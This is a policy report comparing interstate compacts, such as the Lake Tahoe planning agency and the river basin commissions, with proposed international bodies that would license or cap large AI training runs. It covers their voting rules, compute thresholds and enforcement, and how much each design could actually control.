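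The states also expected builders to rush for permits before the new plan was ready. The agency had 18 months to adopt its environmental standards and another year to amend the plan to meet them. The compact therefore halted most new subdivisions and apartment buildings until the agency had amended the plan or until 1 May 1983, whichever came first. In the meantime, cities and counties could not permit more new homes a year than they had in 1978, a total of 1,608 across the region. The compact banned new casinos permanently. Owners could keep casinos that existed or had approval on 4 May 1979, and could rebuild them at the same size.

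### The board and its separate majorities

The Tahoe Regional Planning Agency's board has 14 voting members, seven from each state. Three of the seven on each side come from the counties and cities around the lake. California's governor appoints two more, and the leaders of the two houses of its legislature fill the other two seats. Nevada sends its secretary of state, the head of its conservation department and a governor's appointee. Those three and the state's three local members choose the seventh. A representative of the US president sits on the board without a vote, which was a condition of Congress's consent. According to the agency's *Governing Board* page, a 21-member planning commission advises the board.

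Local governments held three of each state's five seats under the 1969 compact but lost that majority in 1980. The change probably made the agency stricter, because a county collects the taxes from a new hotel while people throughout both states share the damage to the lake.

The number of votes needed depends on the type of decision.

| Decision | Votes needed, out of 14 | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
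| Environmental standards, the regional plan, ordinances and exceptions to them | Four of the seven members from each state | Any four members from one state |
| Approval of a project | Five of the seven members from the state where the project is, and nine overall | Any three members from that state, or any six members |
| Routine business, lawsuits and enforcement | Any eight | Any seven |

A project needs a double majority, meaning nine votes overall with enough of them from the host state. If all seven of the host state's members support the project, it needs two votes from the other state. If only five do, it needs four. The two states have an equal say over general rules, but each has somewhat more say over building on its own side. Four of Nevada's seven members can block a new ordinance, for example, but it takes six to block a building in California that all the Californians want.

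Nevada came to dislike these rules. The Nevada Legislature's *SB271*, passed in 2011, would have withdrawn the state from the compact unless the agency updated its plan and the supermajority requirements were removed. The threat was credible because the compact allows either state to leave by repealing its own law. The agency adopted an updated plan in 2012. In May 2013 the two governors announced an agreement, and the California Legislature's *SB630* records that Nevada agreed to repeal both the withdrawal law and its proposal to change the voting requirements, so the supermajorities remained in place.

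### When a failure to decide meant approval

The original compact had a serious flaw in its default rule, which set what happened if the agency missed its deadline. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-148* (1969) allowed the agency to act only with the support of a majority of the members present from each state. If the agency did not take final action on a proposal within the required 60 days, the proposal was "deemed approved".

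Together, these rules let one state's delegation approve a project by itself. Suppose all ten members attended, three of Nevada's five supported a hotel, and the other seven members opposed it. The agency could not approve the hotel because California's members were against it, and could not reject it because most of Nevada's members were for it. After 60 days, the developer would have an approval despite the seven votes against it.

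Casinos on the Nevada shore divided the two delegations in this way, and several hotel-casinos won approval by default in the 1970s, though developers did not finish all of them. The compact also helped casinos directly by obliging the agency to accept state-licensed businesses on land zoned for them by February 1968. California's own planning agency for the lake went to court. Environmental Law Reporter's *California Tahoe Regional Planning Agency v. Jennings* (1979) summarises a federal appeals ruling that a Nevada county had not violated the compact by approving four hotel-casinos on the south shore. The compact's 1980 text preserved casinos that had been "affirmatively or deemed approved", and it let the builders of certain parking garages go ahead if their approvals survived in court.

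The 1980 revision reversed the default, so a project is now rejected if a motion to approve it falls short of the required votes. The agency now has 180 days to vote after it accepts an application as complete. If it misses that deadline, the applicant may ask a court to compel a vote, but the agency can still approve or reject the project.

An AI compact would need to settle its voting rule and its default rule together. If applications are approved whenever the body fails to decide, requiring a large majority weakens the body, because a few members can prevent it from refusing anything. The same requirement makes the body stricter if a failed vote means refusal. This second arrangement suits an activity that could cause severe and irreversible harm, but it lets a minority block approval. Six of Tahoe's 14 members can stop a project that the other eight want, and the Tahoe compact expressly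 requires written findings only for approvals. AI developers would press for written reasons for refusals as well.

### The Delaware River Basin Commission

The Delaware commission is older and has a simpler structure. *Data Centers and the Delaware River Basin* (Pindar, 2026) describes it as a regional body with the force of law, created in 1961 to manage the river without regard to political boundaries. Its five members are the governors of Delaware, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania and a regional commander of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who represents the federal government (Kavanagh and Amidon, 2025, *The Delaware River Basin Commission*). Each member has one vote, and most decisions need three votes.

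Approval does not require a separate majority from the host state. Three members can approve a reservoir in Pennsylvania over Pennsylvania's objection, or refuse one that Pennsylvania wants. The federal government also has a vote here, whereas at Tahoe it has a seat but no vote. If Congress made federal membership a condition of its consent to an AI compact, these two arrangements would be the obvious models.

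Section 3.8 of the Delaware compact forbids anyone to undertake a project with a "substantial effect on the water resources of the basin" without the approval of the Delaware River Basin Commission. The commission must approve a project that would not substantially impair or conflict with its comprehensive plan. If a project would, the commission can require changes or refuse it. As at Tahoe, a plan guides individual decisions. But the commission's concern is water, so it has no say over what a factory makes or a computer calculates.

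Most of this work is routine. In September 2026 the Delaware River Basin Commission (2026) unanimously approved all 18 projects on its agenda, after a public hearing in August. The applicants included a cheese maker, a trout hatchery and several sewage authorities. Staff may settle the difficult points with applicants before the vote, so unanimous approval does not necessarily mean that the review lacked substance. But review can be slow. The commission held a hearing in February 2026 on a small wastewater plant upgrade, almost 18 months after it received the application in August 2024. An AI developer might plan, train and replace a model in that time.

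### What the river commissions can do about data centres

These commissions' power over water is the closest thing that exists to a regional power to approve AI training. Many large data centres use water for cooling, so a commission can prevent one from operating as designed by refusing it water.

The Susquehanna River Basin Commission, whose members are New York, Pennsylvania, Maryland and the federal government, has used this power. According to its *Water Use and Data Centers* (2025), a project needs approval if it withdraws at least 100,000 gallons a day from rivers or wells, or consumes at least 20,000. Water counts as consumed if it does not return to the river, for example because it evaporates in a cooling tower. The commission first approved a data centre's water use in September 2024, allowing 60,000 gallons a day. By December 2025 it was tracking more than 20 other proposals.

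That first approval was for a campus of Amazon's cloud business in Salem Township, Pennsylvania. Amazon later asked for more water. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission's *Actions Taken at the March 12, 2026 Meeting* (2026) records an approval of up to 129,000 gallons a day, averaged over 30 days. PA Environment Digest's *Susquehanna River Basin Commission Approves Water Withdrawal Requests* (2026) reports that Amazon first requested 277,000. It is unclear whether the commission pressed for the reduction or Amazon changed its plans for other reasons.

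The amount is small for a river basin, about 0.05 percent of the water that all users in the basin consumed in 2020. At the same meeting, the commission approved almost twice as much for a country club and the same for a golf course. Water use is therefore a poor measure of how much computing a site does, and it cannot be used to tell whether the site's chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

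Data centres can also avoid full review through their choice of water supply or cooling. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission's *Data Centers & Water Use* (2026) reports that more and more developers plan to buy from a public water supplier. They then need no approval to withdraw water, and if they consume more than 20,000 gallons a day, they may qualify for a type of general permit. Developers that choose dry cooling may fall below that threshold. By early 2026 the commission had issued only one permit for a hyperscale data centre, the largest type.

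The Delaware River Basin Commission had received no applications from data centres by mid-2026. It counts about sixty operating in its basin, mostly small or medium-sized, and knew of about nine more in planning. The commission explains that the operating centres buy public water instead of running their own withdrawal systems. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that municipal systems supply 97 percent of the water that data centres use nationally. According to a Pennsylvania Municipal League article on the river commissions, the proposed hyperscale sites will have to apply if they exceed the Delaware commission's thresholds.

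Project Washington, the largest data centre proposed in Delaware, shows how little water a very large site may need. It would draw 1.2 gigawatts of electricity, enough for several hundred thousand AI chips. WHYY's *How much water do data centers use* quotes the developer's estimate of 12.7 million gallons of water a year, or about 35,000 a day, which is little more than a quarter of Amazon's allowance. The state's environmental regulators rejected the project, which included 516 diesel generators and a tank farm for their fuel, under a law protecting the coast. Hurdle (2026), in *New bill updates effort to shield Delawareans from high electric rates*, reports that a state board upheld the decision and that the developer said it would go to court. State regulators therefore stopped the project, and the interstate commission had no application to decide.

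The commissions have more influence over the power stations that supply data centres. The Delaware River Basin Commission notes that plants in its basin feed a grid that serves data centres as far away as Virginia and Ohio. PA Environment Digest (2026) lists an April hearing of the Susquehanna commission on a request to withdraw up to 73.2 million gallons a day for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The plant is due to reopen to supply data centres. The request is for more than 500 times Amazon's allowance, although a power plant returns part of the water it withdraws. Refusing such a request could limit the electricity available for AI in several states, but it would also affect every other customer on the grid.

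A compact agency can sometimes extend its reach without a new compact. The Susquehanna commission requires approval for any amount of water used in natural gas development, and it could consider a similar rule for data centres. With such a rule, the commission would learn where the large sites are and could make approval depend on how they cool their machines. It would find it much harder to defend a refusal based on the danger of a model, because the compact gives it power over the river's water for the sake of the river and its users.

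### A four-state compact on AI training

Suppose four states with large data centres formed a compact on the Tahoe model, with the consent of Congress. Their agency could follow the same steps from plan to permit, but for training runs instead of buildings.

| Step | Tahoe | Four-state AI compact |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Condition of water, air, soil, vegetation and noise levels | Capability limits: what a model must not be able to do unless its developer has specified safeguards |
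| Plan | Where and how much people may build | How large runs may be, how fast they may grow and which data centres may host them |
| Ordinances | Rules on sewage, slopes, trees and piers; list of exempt activities | Rules on safety cases, security and testing during a run; a compute threshold below which runs are exempt |
| Permit | Approval of one project, with written findings | Approval of one training run, with written findings |

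A capability limit might bar developers from training a model that could probably attack a power grid without human help, unless they can protect the weights from theft and reliably shut the model down. Officials cannot measure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the plan would translate the limit into a rule they can check. For example, no run might be allowed to use more than three times the compute of the largest earlier run whose model passed the agency's tests.

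If that earlier run used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling would be 6 × 10^26. The agency would immediately reject an application to use 10^27 FLOP, and officials would not have to prove that the model would be dangerous. An application for 5 × 10^26 would comply with the plan. The agency would then check the developer's safety case and security against the ordinances, and the board would vote. As with the house at Tahoe, people would argue about danger mainly when the board adopted the plan.

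Tahoe's voting rules would need some changes for a four-state agency. At Tahoe, either state can block a rule. If each of four states could do the same, one that hoped to attract developers could prevent the agency from adopting any rules. Instead, each state could have three members. New rules might then need a majority of the members from at least three states, and a training run might need two of the host state's three votes and eight of the twelve overall. If the host state's members all supported a run, five of the other nine would have to agree.

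Requiring support from the host state would do less good for AI training than it does at Tahoe. A state has reason to refuse a badly planned hotel because it would bear the traffic and pollution. It has less reason to refuse a training run, which brings it tax revenue, while the harm from a dangerous model could occur anywhere. The overall majority would therefore provide most of the protection. Drafters might keep the host state's veto anyway, because states with many data centres would be reluctant to join without it. They would also have to define the host state for runs split between data centres in two states.

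Timing would be a more serious problem. The Tahoe agency had two and a half years to adopt its standards and revise its plan, and building was restricted in the meantime. If an AI agency took that long and allowed no run larger than those already completed, developers would have a strong reason to train elsewhere. The 1969 compact may be a better model. It required an interim plan within 90 days of the agency's formation and a full plan within 18 months. An AI agency could likewise start with a simple ceiling on run size and a short list of security rules. It would also need a rule for runs already under way, just as the 1980 compact had to address casinos that already had approval.

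### Where the analogy fails

The Tahoe agency governs land, which cannot move, so a developer who wants to build a hotel on the lake must deal with the agency. An AI developer, by contrast, can take a training run elsewhere, and companies are planning many suitable sites. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Center Valley* (2026) counts 12 data centre projects planned along the Savannah River, between Georgia and South Carolina. Six are hyperscale sites, and one belongs to OpenAI. Together the 12 would need about 6,300 megawatts, roughly five times as much as Project Washington. A compact without Georgia and South Carolina would leave developers with obvious alternatives.

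A large data centre takes years to build and connect to the grid, so four states that already had most of the suitable sites could have real control for a while. But their refusals would encourage companies to build the next sites elsewhere, and the agency would gradually lose its power over the largest training runs.

The condition of a lake is also much easier to measure than the danger of a model. Since the 1960s, scientists at Tahoe have lowered a white disc into the water and recorded the depth at which it disappears, so the agency can compare one year with another. People still argue about what caused a change and who should pay to reverse it, but they mostly agree on how clear the water is. No such measurement exists for a model that nobody has trained yet, and experts disagree about what tests of earlier models mean and how far they apply to a larger one. Developers could therefore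 challenge a capability limit more easily than a water-clarity standard, and the board would often have to act on evidence that its own advisers dispute.

Harm to the lake also builds up from many small sources, so it makes sense to cap total building and divide up the allowance. The risk from training may not accumulate this way. Twenty runs of a size that developers already understand might add little danger, while one far larger run could add a great deal. Limiting the size of each run, or the increase from one run to the next, would match this risk better than capping the region's total compute. A total cap makes more sense if the main concern is the overall pace of AI development, but the four states would then need to agree that slowing development was one of the compact's purposes.

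A limit in FLOP would also weaken over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a run just below the limit would produce a more capable model each year. The Tahoe agency can keep a limit on housing density for decades, because a house of a given size has much the same effect on the lake whenever somebody builds it. An AI agency would probably have to revise its limit every year, and each revision would need the votes of several states.

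## Proposed international bodies for AI training

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international bodies for AI training. The proposals differ mainly in who decides whether a developer may start a particular training run. The decision could rest with international inspectors, a national regulator, or one multinational laboratory with a monopoly on large models.

| Type of body | Who decides on a run | What the international body can refuse | Who must join first |
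|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of individual runs | US and Chinese inspectors | A single run | The United States and China |
| Supervised national licences | A national regulator | A finding that a country meets the standards, which the country needs to import advanced chips | The United States and its chip-making allies |
| Certification of countries | Whoever national law puts in charge | A certificate for a country's regulation | A few countries with large markets |
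| One authorised developer | The multinational laboratory | Nothing case by case, because the treaty bans all large runs elsewhere | Probably the United States and China, with some supporters |

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. MIRI published the draft in November 2025 and later revised it.

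The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and allow smaller runs without permission. Developers have already trained models with more than a hundred times as much compute as the upper limit, so the approval procedure would cover only models far smaller than today's best. A company could not seek approval to train a new frontier model unless its run qualified for an exemption.

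For a run in the middle band, the company's government would first report the plan to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the computing involved. The agency's staff could examine the data only under supervision, with a log of what they opened. They could refuse the run solely because they did not get enough access. They could also approve some small changes in advance, so that the company could adjust the training without applying again.

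A developer could use only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. Without this rule, a developer could stay within the size limit and still train a much more capable model with a better algorithm. The agreement also restricts research into such algorithms, and a new method in training code would be evidence of forbidden research.

Inspectors from the United States and China would then check the code against the whitelist at the training site. Training could not begin until they had approved it in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes, and the article does not require them to give a reason. They could not take data or storage devices from the site.

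During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). If it found worrying abilities or behaviour, it could order a pause until it considered the run safe. It could also pause a whole class of runs, for example if the problem came from a method that several companies were using. A government that discovered an unreported run above the limits would have to halt it and could let it resume only with the technical body's approval.

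The technical body's Director-General could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exempted training run could exceed the upper limit under supervision, or a smaller one could be presumed approved.

The MIRI body would therefore hold all four levels of public power: notice, testing, suspension and prior approval. No existing AI regulator has all four. But above the upper limit, the body would mostly enforce a ban.

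### Control by two governments

An Executive Council would govern the technical body. At first, the council would have two members, the United States and China, which would act by consensus and could admit others. Each member could veto any decision of the technical body. The Director-General could lower a size limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

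These vetoes fit the treaty's purpose when inspectors are deciding whether a run may start, because a disagreement means no training. They fit less well once a run is under way, because the right to veto any decision of the technical body, read literally, includes decisions to pause. The United States could therefore cancel a pause of an American run, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The treaty could prevent this by barring council members from vetoing pauses of runs on their own territory.

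Under the draft's definitions, anyone who develops AI outside the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This would include a company that trained an oversized translation model. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a government would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. The council could then demand extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. If other methods failed, or in an emergency, members could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The council would review afterwards whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate.

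A country would also have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, four times the period in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the other countries could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate.

### The version published with the book

The If Anyone Builds It website accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The website's version of the treaty has the same size limits and a similar power to pause, but creates a more conventional organisation, the International Superintelligence Agency.

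| Feature | Revised draft (Scher and colleagues) | Book version (If Anyone Builds It) |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries |
| Council decisions | Consensus, and each member can veto the technical body | A majority for most decisions |
| Approval of a run in the middle band | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Decision by the agency, with silence for 30 days counting as approval |
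| Exemptions | Director-General, subject to veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Information about declared runs | Shared with the United States and China | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation |

The version in *If Anyone Builds It* would have all member countries meet at least once a year in a conference, with one vote each, to set policy and elect ten of the council's 15 members. Those ten could outvote all five permanent members, including the United States and China. Neither country is likely to accept that over a technology they both consider strategic. The revised draft is more realistic about power, but under it a French or Indian developer would need permission from Washington and Beijing while its own government had no vote on the rules.

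The two versions also treat delay differently. Like the 1969 Lake Tahoe compact, the book version treats inaction as approval, so a training run can go ahead if the agency does nothing for 30 days. But the agency can extend this period as often as it likes by saying it needs more time, and the developer's government can only appeal to the Director-General or the council. The revised draft sets no deadline, so the developer has to wait until both sets of inspectors sign.

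### Whether Washington and Beijing would sign

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement must start with both the United States and China because a narrower one would soon fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly all others by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. Members could no longer freely sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

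Taiwan is a particular problem because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept the AI agreement's rules in the same way it accepts international nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows inspections of its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

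Scher and colleagues concede that neither government has the political will for the plan, but argue that it could appear quickly after a crisis or once leaders understood the danger. They also propose building up to the agreement in stages. In MIRI's account, the two countries would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only after they had tested inspection methods together.

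This reply is reasonable, since arms control has often grown in stages, but it deals less well with secrecy. American and Chinese inspectors would read the code of companies in each other's countries. The draft acknowledges that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

The ban on frontier training reduces the risk of theft through inspections, because inspectors would see only modest runs that used methods already on a list. But if a body approved frontier runs, as a compact with a 10^26 FLOP threshold would, its inspectors would see the most valuable code in the industry.

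Another worry is that a system for tracking chips and watching researchers would be useful to authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest limiting the purposes for which officials may use their powers. Even so, a government could do considerable harm to a laboratory it dislikes by telling its inspectors not to sign.

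### National licences and an International AI Agency

A less drastic approach leaves each decision to the country where the training takes place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system might grow out of existing rules. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier training runs, then submit a risk assessment such as a safety case. Eventually they might need a national regulator's approval before each run, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

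An International AI Agency would supervise these national systems but could not refuse a training run. It would develop common standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help more countries share in the benefits of AI. It could start with light checks, such as whether companies had published the documents they promised, and later audit data centres.

The agency's leverage would come from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Members would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country not found to comply with the agency's standards. Belfield argues that this would be effective because chips go out of date within months or years, so a country cannot simply stockpile them. A country could regain access by complying.

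Relatively few governments would have to agree at the start, because the companies that dominate advanced chip production are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each nuclear-related good that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies and to exclude China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger over export controls, and fear of espionage. Critics could fairly object that this would deepen the rivalry and leave one of the two leading AI countries unsupervised. Belfield replies that the United States already denies China advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. China might not see this as much of a concession, since its rivals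 would write the standards and judge whether it had met them.

Withholding chips is also a slow sanction. A developer that already has enough chips could finish a run before the agency established that its government was not complying. The sanction would be weakest against the United States, where many leading developers and chip designers are based. If the US regulator approved a run that the agency thought reckless, it is hard to see who would cut off the supply.

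### Why the IAEA is not a licensing body

Belfield takes the IAEA as his model, and many politicians have called for "an IAEA for AI". The comparison can mislead anyone who wants an international body to approve training runs, because national regulators, rather than the IAEA, license nuclear power stations. The IAEA's inspectors check that a country is not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons.

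Under the standard inspection agreement that accompanies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country declares its nuclear material and gives the International Atomic Energy Agency design information about its facilities. Inspectors measure the material, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the declarations. They can examine a facility's design, but they have no general right to forbid its construction.

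Article XII of the agency's founding statute gives it a power closer to issuing permits. The agency can approve the design of equipment and facilities, including reactors, to make sure that they will not serve a military purpose, that they meet health and safety standards and that inspectors can do their work. But this power applies only to projects that the agency supports or for which the parties have requested its safeguards.

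In 2006, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December. Iran continued to enrich uranium despite the sanctions. The agency could document the problem and refer it to more powerful institutions, but it could not close Iran's enrichment facilities.

An AI body copied exactly from the IAEA would therefore receive notice of training and could inspect it, but could not refuse it. In 1946 the United States proposed a much more powerful international nuclear authority, which would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous nuclear activities and licensed the rest. The plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, would also have prevented the great powers from vetoing punishment for violations. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and wanted the United States to destroy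 its atomic bombs first. The plan failed, and the IAEA that followed in 1957 was much weaker. The MIRI draft seems to reflect part of this history, because it gives the two strongest countries the vetoes that Baruch wanted to remove.

Belfield replies to three other criticisms of the comparison. Some critics say that countries agree less about the danger of AI than they did about that of nuclear weapons. He answers that independent tests of models will produce evidence they can agree on. Others argue that software is intangible, so it cannot be inspected. He accepts this for a finished model but not for training, which needs enormous amounts of visible equipment and power. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Still others call the IAEA a failure. He replies that by most assessments it has been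 remarkably successful, and that its inspections began modestly and took more than a decade to reach their modern form.

These replies defend inspection well, but they do not make the IAEA a precedent for international licensing. Belfield's design does not need such a precedent, because national regulators would issue the permits. In one respect, his agency would have a harder job than the IAEA, whose inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether some is missing. His inspectors would have to judge whether a national regulator was right to call a training run safe, and competent experts may disagree about that.

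### National supervision below a global ceiling

National regulators might approve training they should refuse, especially if their governments want to win a race to develop AI. Several proposals therefore set an international limit on what these regulators can approve. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests two thresholds. Above the lower one, developers would face closer monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by the country where they train. Above the higher one, training would be prohibited by default, whatever the national regulator thought.

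Miotti has returned to this idea several times. *Taking control* (2023), which he wrote with Akash Wasil, recommends a "global compute cap". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would have national authorities approve safety plans for the riskiest permitted systems, and would ban training above a cap that only an international agreement could lift.

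In these designs, the member countries decide together only whether to raise the ceiling. They would not examine individual training runs below it. The United States and China would again have to join first, because they have the most computing power and a ceiling that either one ignored would mainly restrain the other.

A fixed ceiling has the weaknesses of any limit based on compute, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering it as algorithms improve. But an ambitious government could not persuade its own regulator to make an exception, and other countries would need to check only the size of a training run, not whether someone had assessed it properly.

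### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulation rather than license companies or AI projects. This jurisdictional certification would cover only civilian AI, so a military training run would fall outside it.

GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a country could fail certification because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce adequate rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* describes how other countries would respond through trade. They could ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised hardware to them.

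The proposal draws on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. In aviation, for example, the United States checks whether other countries supervise their airlines according to international standards, and a poor result limits those airlines' access to the American market. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. This gave the Mexican government a strong reason to improve its own supervision, without foreign officials inspecting each Mexican aircraft before take-off.

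The organisation could therefore refuse only to certify a country. Developers would need permission for a training run only if the certification standard required it. If the standard required prior approval, every certified country would have to introduce permits. If it required only safety reports and audits, a country with rules like those of Illinois might qualify.

Countries with large markets would have to join first, because a trade ban by a small importer would be a weak deterrent. They could begin without universal agreement, so this approach would be easier to start than the MIRI draft. This approach would also be less intrusive, since foreign inspectors would not need to read a company's code.

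The import ban is the weak point. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether an engineer used an AI model to design it, let alone where the model was trained. Governments could instead require importers to prove that their goods comply. The United States does this with goods from China's Xinjiang region, which it presumes were made with forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. But AI may soon contribute to almost everything companies make, so a strict ban could block nearly all trade with a country, and governments would hesitate to impose one on a major trading partner.

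Like any threat to market access, the trade ban also does little about models that developers keep in-house. Export controls on chips would help, and they bring the proposal closer to Belfield's. He considers the difference between the two proposals one of degree, with his agency monitoring companies and data centres and the International AI Organization monitoring mainly governments. He also points out that the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies are not backed by an equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

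### One laboratory with exclusive rights

Hausenloy and colleagues propose an international treaty to create the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a single, highly secure laboratory that alone could train models above a set size. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) Large training runs anywhere else would be illegal, so there would be no applications to assess.

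Member countries would enforce the ban mainly by ordering cloud-computing companies to block runs above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would need no new monitoring within each country because the providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. Such orders would not be enough for a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would have to enforce the limit on itself. The proposal adds stricter controls on chips, including a directory of their locations and export restrictions on countries that do not join or that break the rules.

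The laboratory's researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would move to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise wait for a breakthrough. The first products would probably be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, and members would share the benefits.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that powerful countries such as the United States and China could lead the project with a group of supporters, and that every other country should be able to join. They acknowledge that broad membership conflicts with security, because each new country brings more people who might leak or steal a model. As a compromise, they would let many countries take part in the ban but far fewer in the most sensitive research.

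They also concede that a monopoly could slow safety research, since several teams with different ideas would probably make faster progress than one. They would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, although this would somewhat weaken security and control. They do not discuss whether a global ban is politically feasible. That is a large omission, because governments would have to force the leading companies to give up the work they have staked their future on.

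A monopoly also removes the separation between developer and regulator. MAGIC would both train the models and decide whether to go ahead, and its scientists and member governments might all be eager for results. *Taking control* partly answers this concern by arguing that a worldwide cap would free the laboratory from the pressure of a race, and that the paper's version of MAGIC would allow innovation only after world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. This is a plausible defence against commercial pressure, but it would be stronger if a separate body, with its own staff, had to approve each of the laboratory's training runs.

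Belfield describes a joint project that would be easier to start, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, gradually take in the remaining frontier projects, and later seek agreements with rival countries. It would not need China's consent at the start, but China would probably see it as an attempt to win the race, and respond by speeding up its own work.

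### What governments supported in 2026

Governments have so far been more cautious than the researchers. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of countries in calling for stronger control of frontier AI. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carries the names of the president of the European Commission and of leaders and ministers from about twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

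The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

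None of these tasks includes permitting, refusing or suspending a training run. The testing would take place after training and before deployment. The institution would convene governments once a model had crossed a capability threshold, which may also be after training, and the call does not specify what the governments could then decide. A country could fulfil the duty to explore an institution merely by holding a meeting.

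Of the four designs, the proposed institution most resembles the International AI Organization or an early version of Belfield's agency. Both start from common standards and some way of checking that countries meet them. But the call sets no penalty for countries that don't, whereas the researchers' designs rely on trade bans or chip controls to make countries comply.

The membership is another weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The group therefore lacked the United States and China, the two countries that the MIRI draft needs. Of the five places that Belfield considers essential to chip production, only the Netherlands had signed. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which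 gives the group some potential leverage, but the call does not mention using it.

The signatories left the statement open for others to join. In the same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The G20 could matter more than the statement because the United States and China are both members.

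The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. As announced, these arrangements let the two governments exchange information but give neither any say over the other's training runs. They resemble the secure channels that MIRI places early in its staged plan. The next step in that plan would require each country to notify the other of major training runs before they begin, which is still well short of requiring prior approval.

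## Deciding which training runs need approval

An approval body needs a rule that lets developers work out, before they begin training, whether they must apply. Most proposals use a compute threshold, because a developer can estimate a run's compute in advance and an inspector can check the estimate. But compute predicts a model's abilities only roughly, and developers need less of it each year to reach the same abilities.

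### Estimating the size of a run

For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate size:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Software divides text into tokens, each usually a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and training takes about four more per parameter to calculate how to correct the parameters.

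Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

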